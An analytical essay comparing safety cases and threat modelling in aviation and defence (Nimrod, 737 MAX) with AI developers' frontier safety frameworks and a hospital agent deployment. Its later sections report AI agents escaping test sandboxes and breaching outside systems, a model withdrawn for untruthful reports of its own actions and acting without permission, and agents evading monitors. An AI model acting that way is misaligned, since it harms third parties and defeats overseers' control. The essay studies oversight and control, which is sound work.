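In 2018 Drew Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make operational work safer. *Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, reports that Rae's group attributed it to duplication, generalisation and over-specification. The hospital would be duplicating work if its privacy, security and medication committees each required a separate list of the agent's threats. It would be generalising too far if it required the same analysis for the tool that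 summarises canteen comments, and over-specifying if it turned a sensible question, such as whether the dose looks right, into a twelve-field form.

Checks are easier to add than to remove. An incident creates pressure to add a check, and a manager who adds one has visibly responded. Little prompts anyone to remove a check, and whoever does risks being blamed for the next accident. If a hospital has three incidents a year, adds two checks after each and removes one check a year, it will have 25 more checks after five years.

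Raheemy and colleagues held focus groups with 29 construction safety professionals and observed work on 11 building sites for about 200 hours. According to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), one participant spent over 90 minutes each morning filling in overlapping forms, and one crew heard the same hazard information in three meetings on the same day. The researchers concluded that clutter depends on how people carry out an activity, so a briefing may be useful at one company and a waste of time at another. A hospital that applied this finding to threat modelling might keep the practice but check whether anyone has ever read particular parts of the output, such as the "attacker motivation" column.

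Raheemy and colleagues argue that clutter uses up attention that could go to dangerous work, but they acknowledge that nobody has established a direct causal link with serious injuries or deaths. Much of the evidence is workers' opinion. An electrician can judge whether a form fits the job but is in a poor position to judge whether it prevents an accident that happens once in thirty years. The Australian Water Association describes a case study in which removing clutter improved productivity, workmanship and conversation about safety. But the crews did highly repetitive, routine work, which has little in common with introducing a new AI system on a hospital ward.

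A long risk assessment can still miss the failure that occurs. The control system of Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency, had a 472-page quantitative risk assessment. The preventer failed because the pipe had buckled and the device could not cut through it, a possibility the assessment did not include.

### The analysis outlives its assumptions

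Feltoe calls a HAZOP "meaningless" for any part of a plant that engineers later modify without change control. In Australia, the officials drew up their risk register assuming that a few large contractors would install the insulation and train the workers. The government then decided to pay householders directly and let them hire any small business. It is doubtful whether anyone revised the risk assessment.

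An assumption can also go wrong when other organisations rely on a test that did not fully match real use. In 2006 GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a 787 battery to cause a short circuit. The neighbouring cells did not catch fire, so the company concluded that such a failure would stay within one cell. But it had tested a development version of the battery, below the maximum operating temperature and in a set-up that did not fully match the aircraft. Thales, which designed the system around the battery, relied on the conclusion in its fault tree and FMEA. Boeing relied on Thales, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed Boeing's analysis.

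The resulting safety assessment put the chance of a cell venting smoke at far less than one in a million flight hours. Two batteries failed within the first 52,000 flight hours. Each organisation in the chain could cite the others' approval, but nobody had added evidence about whether fire would spread between cells. The hospital would be in the same position if it accepted the vendor's safety analysis, the vendor had accepted the model developer's, and the developer had tested an earlier model on letters in a different format.

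### The Nimrod

The Nimrod was a British patrol aircraft that entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 was on a mission over Afghanistan with 14 people aboard. Eleven minutes after mid-air refuelling, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded before they could land, killing everyone aboard.

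Fuel had most likely collected in a dry bay, a compartment that should contain no fuel, and ignited on a hot pipe. The pipe was part of the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air between engines so that the crew could restart them in flight. It ran through the bottom of the bay, close to fuel pipes. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* traces the danger to design decisions made in 1969, 1979 and 1989, so anyone who examined the bay in 2001 could have found it.

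In 2001 BAE Systems, the company responsible for the Nimrod aircraft's design, began a safety case for the whole fleet on behalf of the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's Nimrod project team managed the contract, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The case cost about £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, later examined it for the government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

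The people involved in the Nimrod safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for over thirty years, and they saw the safety case as a way to document that belief. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, Haddon-Cave called the exercise "archaeological" because it meant digging out old design data when it should have been a fresh analysis.

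Even so, the search partly worked, because BAE's analysts listed the fire risk from the duct as hazard H73. But they left 40% of their hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. H73 was among these hazards, and for many of them the analysts had recommended only further work.

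At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team accepted the work, as did QinetiQ, the independent adviser, which had not read BAE's reports. The hazard that would destroy XV230 was still open in the safety case QinetiQ approved.

The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself. It graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable", which made the risk tolerable on the ministry's scale, and took no further action. For two years after the handover, nothing about H73 changed except its entry in the records. Army Technology reports that the head of the team, Baber, told the inquest that a higher grade would have been correct and would have led to further action.

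### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the maneuvering characteristics augmentation system (MCAS), which could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. On 29 October 2018 in Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 in Ethiopia, a false reading from one sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

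Boeing originally designed MCAS for a rare high-speed manoeuvre. It could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees, and only if the aircraft was both at a steep angle to the airflow and under a high g-force. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, so a wrong reading of the angle was enough to activate it.

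The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing this change. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not. Those engineers were relying on a description of a weaker system than the one Boeing was going to sell.

The assessment also depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would notice within seconds that the tail surface was moving and correct it, as they would if it ran away for any other reason. America's National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this movement in a simulator without the sensor failure that would cause it. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also shook the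 pilots' control column to warn of a stall and set off alerts about speed and altitude. MCAS could also start again each time the pilots corrected the movement.

On this assessment, a disaster required MCAS to activate wrongly and the pilots to fail to correct it. But these events were no more independent than the hospital's safeguards against a plausible wrong dose, because one broken sensor caused the first and made the second more likely. Boeing had a warning in 2012, when one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic, according to a 2020 congressional report.

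Several of these mechanisms were present in the review of the design. The FAA commissioned an international panel of regulators, which published its findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) explains that the FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, and that the panel found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of them. Insurance Journal (2019) adds that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design, and that those specialists were not sufficiently aware of MCAS. Reuters reported that the panel also found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a "complete and integrated function". Specialists could therefore approve their own parts of the system without anyone checking how the parts worked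 together.

The assumption about pilots persisted after the first crash. FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019) notes that nine days after that crash, the agency ordered airlines to add the procedure for a runaway tail surface to the flight manual. Until the second crash four months later, the main protection against MCAS still depended on a crew recognising the problem in time and following the procedure.

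### Was it the process, or a failure to follow it?

Defenders of structured analysis reply that people in these cases did not follow the process properly. One of the companies involved in the Nimrod work took this position, admitting failings in "our application of our internal processes and procedures" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*). If that is right, the remedy is to apply the process better.

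For the Nimrod, the defence is at least partly right, because the method put the duct on the hazard list. If BAE's analysts had finished classifying their hazards, or QinetiQ had read the reports, H73 would probably have received serious attention. This supports structured search, and it counts against the view that the ministry would have done better with no safety case.

A process that allows sign-off with 40% of the hazards still open is a poor one, even if everyone who uses it breaks a rule. The company, the ministry's team and the independent adviser all erred towards sign-off, and each had reason to want the job finished, so it is hard to blame three unrelated lapses. Haddon-Cave (2017) lists "audits of process only" and prior assumptions of safety among the faults of military safety cases generally, so he clearly did not think the problem was confined to one project.

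The 737 MAX is more damaging to the defence. Failing to document the stronger MCAS and putting pressure on delegated staff were departures from good practice, and a more faithful application might have caught the change. But Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that the assumption about pilots was consistent with the industry's guidelines and also wrong. A team that followed the guidelines to the letter could therefore have given MCAS the same rating. *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (Roll Call, 2019) reports that the international panel also found the FAA's certification requirements had not kept pace with the growing complexity of aircraft systems.

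Defenders also point out that investigators found these faults because somebody had written things down. This is true of the Nimrod. BAE Systems (2009) acknowledged that a Board of Inquiry had identified the mistakes in the company's safety review by 2007, and without the hazard log nobody could have shown that H73 was open at the handover. The record also helped to bring about reform, which would have been much harder if the analysts had only discussed the duct in a meeting. In December 2009 Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

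The problem with this argument is that the same log was available in 2004, two years before the fire, and an engineer could have read the entry for H73 in a few minutes. The certification documents for MCAS were less useful, even in hindsight, because they did not describe the whole function or its final version. Investigators had to rely partly on people's accounts to reconstruct what had happened.

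Neither accident shows how often analyses go wrong in this way. Rae and Alexander chose large disasters because they come with detailed reports, and did not compare them with projects where nothing happened. Investigators don't hold inquiries when a safety case works, for example by leading an engineer to move a pipe. Rae and Alexander cite an estimate that about 20% of accidents involve a hazard that a safety activity could reasonably have been expected to identify but did not.

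Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of trying to show there was none. Rae and Alexander agree with the intention but think he ignored the confusion that renaming an established practice would cause. The UK Ministry of Defence has kept the old name. Its guidance now has one section on reviewing and approving assumptions, and another on what to do if a safety case shows that the system is not safe enough. The number of projects that have needed the second section would be a better measure of the reform than the guidance.

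## What do AI developers and regulators require, and how has it performed?

AI developers and regulators mostly require written frameworks and let developers decide how to look for threats. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test got into the systems of real organisations. OpenAI's agents were responsible for the best-known case. OpenAI had written more than a year earlier that a model might get around the barriers meant to contain it, but this did not make the organisation its agents attacked any safer.

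### What the rules require

In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer sets out how it will assess severe risks from its models and decide on safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and a developer piloted the first such policy that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but California law and EU rules now call for them.

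*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) summarises California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. Developers must also assess the risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and summarise that risk every quarter. They must report safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and protect whistleblowers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, requires developers to evaluate and mitigate "systemic" risks. Both SB 53 and the Code cover loss of control over an AI system, but Carlucci and colleagues point out that neither defines it fully enough to guide consistent oversight.

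OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both California and the EU, shows how one large developer understands its duties. Its section on identifying risks mentions "a variety of structured processes" without naming one. If California or the EU had required a particular method, OpenAI would presumably have named it. The company also promises to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might stop holding. This is probably the most useful commitment in the document. BAE's analysts and Boeing's both relied on beliefs that nobody went back to check, and an inspector with a list of such conditions could ask about each one.

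OpenAI (2026) still calls its older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework commits the company to keeping a threat model for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each threat model leads to two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". An AI model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. One that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

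OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions, including that OpenAI can measure it. This condition makes sense for a framework that depends on thresholds, but it puts dangers that are hard to test in a "research" category with looser requirements. In the April 2025 version, that category included long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

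Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version, requires stronger security as models become more capable. According to Carlucci and colleagues, it also provides for a responsible scaling officer, an anonymous channel for reporting breaches, and oversight by the board and a separate trust.

| | What it mainly fixes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Documents: a published framework, quarterly summaries, incident reports | State authorities, who receive the incident reports |
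| EU Code of Practice | An activity and a document: assess and mitigate systemic risks, and describe how | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Preparedness Framework | A threat model for each tracked danger, and an outcome: no deployment until OpenAI has "sufficiently" minimised the risk | OpenAI's advisory group, its leadership and a committee of its board |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Security that rises with capability, and internal roles | Anthropic's scaling officer, its board and the trust |

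None of the four appears to prescribe a method such as STPA. The Preparedness Framework comes closest to requiring a particular outcome, but OpenAI decides whether it has achieved that outcome. Its advisory group approves the threat models and recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject those recommendations.

All this concerns disasters far larger than those a hospital faces. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and the *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A patient's death from a wrong dose falls far below both thresholds. The hospital therefore can't assume that the company behind its agent's model has considered medication errors, however thorough that company's framework is.

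### Three safety methods and one coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues asked whether established safety methods could find problems that model tests would miss. They studied a generic developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code for the company's own systems. They based this developer on public frameworks, laws, risk reports and system cards (the reports developers publish about new models). They gave it a reasonable set of protections, including restricted environments for agents, automated monitoring and human review of code.

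They considered fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP but set them aside, partly because people might lose control of an AI system gradually, without any single component failing. Instead they used STPA and two less widely known methods. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks an early description of a system for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for harm that can build up from ordinary variation in how people and machines do their work.

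For STECA, they combined the public material into one description and extracted 21 control relationships, each with a controller, an action, something to be controlled and a feedback channel. They found about 50 points where the description was incomplete or inconsistent. Developers describe monitoring and code review in fair detail, so most of the points about those areas concerned whether the safeguards were fast or large enough. Developers write much less about who is in charge.

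Four actions had no named owner: maintaining the policy on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries, pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California law requires the risk assessment and the incident reports. The missing owner for a pause may matter more in practice, because a hospital could have a working switch for turning off its agent and still find at night that no one on the ward knows who is allowed to use it.

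Carlucci and colleagues also found that an executive can widen deployment by authorising temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody is named as able to withdraw that permission. Their own table of controls slightly weakens this finding, because it lists the same executive as able to "authorise or restrict" deployment scope as part of general decisions about scaling. The gap is therefore in who can pull back a model that is already in use, which is still a serious power to leave unassigned.

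The STPA analysis identified eight hazards, one of which is that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. For example, someone might order an agent to stop only after it has done the damage, because the warning arrived late or the company's approval procedure took too long. Carlucci and colleagues cite a delay of about 30 minutes between an agent's activity and human review at one developer. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

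With FRAM, they described four ways in which well-designed controls could wear away:

- Staff grant exceptions, drop alerts that never catch anything, and leave review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each change is sensible, but they all reduce safety, and they do so at the same time.
- The company switches to a new model overnight while its monitors are still calibrated to the old one.
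- The agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, so they check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

The last of these applies directly to the hospital. If the agent shows a persuasive reason beside each proposed dose, the clinician may end up assessing the reason instead of the dose. Careful clinicians can do this too, since the problem does not come from haste.

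The findings have limits, most of which Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. They worked only from public sources, so they can't tell whether a duty has no owner or the owner just isn't public. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but they had only descriptions of how people are supposed to work. Other analysts could reasonably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They had no data on frequency or severity, so they didn't rank their findings, and it is unclear whether three or thirty of the roughly 50 incomplete or inconsistent points matter.

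The study concludes that tests of the model alone would not have produced these findings, which is surely right, since no test of a model can show who has the authority to pause it. But the study did not compare the methods with unaided experts, and a good lawyer who read the same documents might also have noticed that nobody was responsible for pausing a model. The study therefore shows that the methods can be used on AI developers and produce sensible questions, but not how many of those questions people would have asked anyway.

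### When agents left the test

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* recounts that Anthropic then said its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that these evaluations had been misconfigured and that three organisations were affected. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during its own cybersecurity tests. Britain's AI minister told The Indian Express that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly".

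OpenAI wrongly assumed that the test environment would contain the agents. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the company acknowledged its existing safety assumptions had not been strong enough. In Anthropic's case, the word "misconfigured" suggests that people had set up a test differently from how they thought they had. For AISI, the minister's statement doesn't make clear whether the environment failed to contain the agents or whether the institute deliberately let them reach outside systems and trusted them not to misuse that access. These failures call for different remedies. Having a second person check the settings would help with a misconfiguration but do little against an agent that can get around correct settings.

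Containment is especially hard to rely on in tests of hacking ability. Developers run these tests because they don't know how good a model is at breaking into systems, and the sandbox is itself a system that a good enough model might break out of. The developer therefore has less reason to trust the sandbox when the model does well on the test. An analyst who treated "the agent tries something it shouldn't" and "the sandbox fails" as independent events would make the same mistake as the hospital that multiplies the error rates of its clinician and its dose limit.

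OpenAI had anticipated part of this. In its April 2025 framework, it warned that a model with strong cyber abilities and long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxing or monitoring, and that such a model "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". But for a model at the High level, the framework required safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment". The threat arose earlier, during a test, so this requirement did not apply. The *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

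Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told The Indian Express that external evaluators currently examine the finished model, while much of the harm can occur earlier, during training and internal testing. He wants outsiders to assess the training process itself.

Tests before deployment can also miss problems that appear only with use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and gave to some of its staff. The model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

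### Would a more formal analysis have questioned the sandbox?

A team using STPA to analyse the test would probably have had to write down something like "the agent attacks a system outside the test" and explain how that could happen, because STPA doesn't let a team count on a safeguard. The team would then have looked for feedback and asked who would notice the attack, how soon, and whether they could stop the agent.

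OpenAI later replayed the July activity through monitoring it had built since. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the point when they breached Hugging Face. If that is right, the same sandbox failure could have happened without harm to Hugging Face, provided someone was watching and had the authority to act.

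The replay is an easy test, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done. A live case in September is better evidence. A model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. Containment had failed again, even after OpenAI had worked hard for two months to strengthen it, but this time the company noticed quickly.

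A formal analysis could also have missed the July attack. The study by Carlucci and colleagues, published the month before, covered a related subject, coding agents inside a developer. To keep the analysis manageable, they limited their system to the company and defined losses from its point of view, a choice they noted seems to understate what is at stake for society. Under that definition, an attack on another company counts as a loss mainly through the trouble it causes the developer. They also dropped a scenario in which data leaks out through side effects of the agent's work, because it seemed unrealistic given the protections they had assumed. However, their warning about late intervention fits the 30 hours very well.

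People also disagree about what sort of failure the July incident was, which affects who would have done the analysis. Anita Gurumurthy, executive director of IT for Change, told The Indian Express that it was more a misalignment problem than a security problem, because the agent drifted away from its task. The newspaper also cites a paper by the Google researcher Mihai Christodorescu and colleagues, who think developers should build the software around a model on the assumption that the model will make mistakes or be manipulated. If a developer's security team looks only for outside attackers and its alignment team looks only at the model, the sandbox could easily end up being neither team's responsibility.

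Public accounts do not show whether anyone at OpenAI wrote a threat model for this test, or whether somebody questioned the sandbox and was overruled. Without records from before July, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI needed a better way to find threats or a better way to act on one it had already described. Its earlier warning about sandboxing makes the second more plausible. That warning resembles the Nimrod's hazard H73, which was on the hazard list for years.

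### Did the frameworks change any decisions?

The frameworks did affect OpenAI's actions after July. In early August, the company concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then extended its strictest monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. It had paused training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face incident and the Critical threshold as reasons for the new safeguards, so it is hard to say what the threshold would have achieved without the incident.

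Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the company let some training and testing of Astra continue in environments that met its new requirements, while many other workloads stayed paused. That may have been consistent with the rule if the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, but it was up to OpenAI to decide whether they did. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. According to The Free Press Journal, much of the existing version dated from 2023.

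Under its new monitoring rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds could therefore take 360 actions in the hour after the first sign of trouble. OpenAI has since shortened the final step, which is stopping the activity. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November safety post, describes a central control that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds after someone gives the order. It also reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape.

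Later that month, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done, and because it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is the clearest case of a safety finding stopping a release, and the tests behind it were clearly not a compliance exercise. But they measured a finished model's behaviour, so the case provides little evidence about whether structured threat modelling would have helped.

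### Safety cases before training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before they train a frontier model with reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Under the technical part of the proposal, as described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, and automatically pause a run after a serious alert. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

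In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi outlines the organisational part. Staff would record dissent and imagine in advance how the run might go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve it. The developer would set out the remaining risks, investigate incidents and publish information about them. These are sensible answers to some of the failures in older industries. A written objection, for example, makes it harder for managers to claim later that nobody raised the problem. But all three approvers work for the developer, and thezvi would like the board and members of the technical staff to have a veto as well.

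He also worries about relying on a list of risks, since a list can't include what nobody thought of. He wants an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. Counting these attempts seems important, because if only successful escapes count, a developer with a good sandbox will have a clean record until a more capable model escapes.

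OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also trains frontier models without live internet access and no longer relies on sandboxing alone. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the safety cases themselves have become much more rigorous in seven weeks.

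Writing one may be worthwhile even if it falls short. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the value to come from clearer thinking. His example is a problem that is too rare to show up in tests but common enough to occur in use. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks. A developer who runs 1,000 tests has a

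0.9999^1000 = 0.90,

or 90%, chance of seeing nothing wrong, but would get about 100 dangerous events in a million real tasks. Someone who has to write "the model does not do this" and then support it will run into this problem quickly. The same article warns that people who set out to build an argument for safety may also talk themselves into it, as the Nimrod's analysts did.

### Does safety engineering fit general-purpose AI?

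A more basic objection is that safety engineering assumes a boundary around the system and a known range of operating conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment in "a given context". Engineers can test an aircraft up to its maximum speed and altitude, but a general-purpose model has no such limits. The same model might summarise comments about a canteen and search for flaws in software, and its developer can't list every use in advance or test each one.

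What a model can do is also uncertain. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques can get more out of the same model later. This makes it hard to write a safety case, which needs an estimate of the most the model could do.

Many safety methods also assume that nothing inside the system is working against them. Carlucci and colleagues note that FRAM attributes variation to people and machines doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately adapts to avoid its monitors. They also had to override FRAM's assumption that technology behaves consistently. An earlier version of Anthropic's scaling policy included some commitments to safety cases, but the company conceded that it was not yet obvious how to rule out certain threats once AI systems have sophisticated strategic abilities.

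Analysing a deployment instead of a model partly answers the objection. Carlucci and colleagues did this, and were able to use STECA and STPA in their standard form. Mylius had already applied STPA to a similar internal agent. The hospital agent is an even better fit, because it works on particular wards, with one ordering system and a limited set of actions. The hospital can write down the agent's boundary and operating range, and forbid anything outside them. The objection is therefore weak for most deployments in ordinary organisations, but strong against any claim that a general-purpose model is safe regardless of how it is deployed.

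Training a frontier model falls somewhere in between. A training run has a physical boundary, the cluster of computers and its outside connections, but the agents in July and September crossed the boundary that was supposed to contain them. A safety case for training therefore has to include the boundary among the claims that need evidence, whereas a case for a chemical plant might take its fence as given. Developers also have to renew that evidence as the model improves. OpenAI now has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the research environment. This provides the right kind of evidence, but it can't show what the next, more capable model will be able to do.

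### Who would check

OpenAI has asked for binding rules. In September, Lehane (2026) called on its behalf for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). On 30 November, its chief executive and its president proposed that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond agreed limits (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). They want the first limit to depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. They also cited the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's September pause as a reason for common standards, since a developer that stops alone loses ground to its rivals.

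OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations to determine when a model has reached a limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from having a model reason step by step. OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Unless that changes, each developer would measure for itself whether its model had reached the point at which it had to give others an explanation.

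## Does using a language model for the analysis help?

A language model can do much of the analysis. It will do tedious work such as filling in all 52 cells of the hospital's STRIDE table, and it can supply an entry on prompt injection even if nobody on the team has heard of it. It is still unknown whether teams that use one overlook fewer real threats. The few studies so far suggest that a model lengthens the list of threats and covers well-known flaws well, but that people are poor at rejecting its false entries.

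Using a language model saves a lot of effort. The students who applied STRIDE to a publishing system needed about 25 person-hours per team. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) used language models to carry out dozens of STPA analyses, which cost some tens of dollars in total. On three systems, including an infusion pump, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe commands per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. If an engineer needs five minutes to judge each command, the first list takes under four hours and the second more than fifteen. Most of the work has moved from writing the list to judging it, and a hurried team can skip the judging and still show an auditor a list of 183 unsafe commands.

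In a post prompted by an article on GPT-5.4, Shostack calls a chatbot's threat analysis bad but "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". He objects partly because it starts from assets and attackers instead of his four questions, which other practitioners might not mind. His wider point is harder to dismiss. People need some skill in threat modelling to judge the output, but those with the least skill have the most reason to ask a chatbot.

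### How much do the models find?

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, tested threat-modelling tools against known security flaws instead of an expert's list of threats. They used two applications deliberately built with flaws for training, a cloud system with 7 known flaws and a mock bank with 63. They gave diagrams and descriptions of both applications to their own tool, which runs on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a fixed STRIDE library. An expert then checked, for each flaw, whether any reported threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

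GPT-5 covered all 7 flaws in the cloud system, and Microsoft's tool covered 4. Of the bank's 63 flaws, GPT-5 covered 46 from the diagram alone, 54 with some extra documentation, and 52 with even more. Merging the two sets of results that used extra documentation raised coverage to 58, which fits the earlier suggestion that starting a fresh search finds things that a longer search misses. Microsoft's tool covered 35 of the bank's flaws and missed all 10 in its AI customer support.

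Adamov and colleagues did not count false positives. They treated generated threats that matched no known flaw as valid, so a tool would not be penalised for reporting too many. The known flaws are also more familiar than a problem such as an out-of-date approval in a hospital. They were considered worth teaching, and GPT-5 may have encountered them in training, although the researchers renamed the applications to reduce that risk.

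No human team did the same task, so the best total of 65 flaws out of 70 can't be compared with the students' recall of 0.36. An earlier benchmark compared model-based tools with human novices and experts, and the tools were particularly poor at finding the expert-level threats. But both that benchmark and Adamov and colleagues tested models older than the strongest now available, so neither result shows the limit of what current models can do.

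### Can software check the analysis?

In the STPA tool that Tetteh and colleagues built, a language model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary code then creates a slot for each of STPA's four ways a command can be unsafe, for every controller and command. The model must fill every slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip the case where the hospital agent carries out an order too late. But a controller missing from the model's proposed control structure gets no slots, just as the mail server got no cells until someone added it to the hospital's diagram.

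The tool then runs eight automatic checks for vague wording, passive voice, overconfidence, unverified safety standards, missing confidence levels, missing limitations, sensitive data and broken links between items. If any check reports an error, the tool does not produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer writes down a reason for the override. The engineer can always read the working version.

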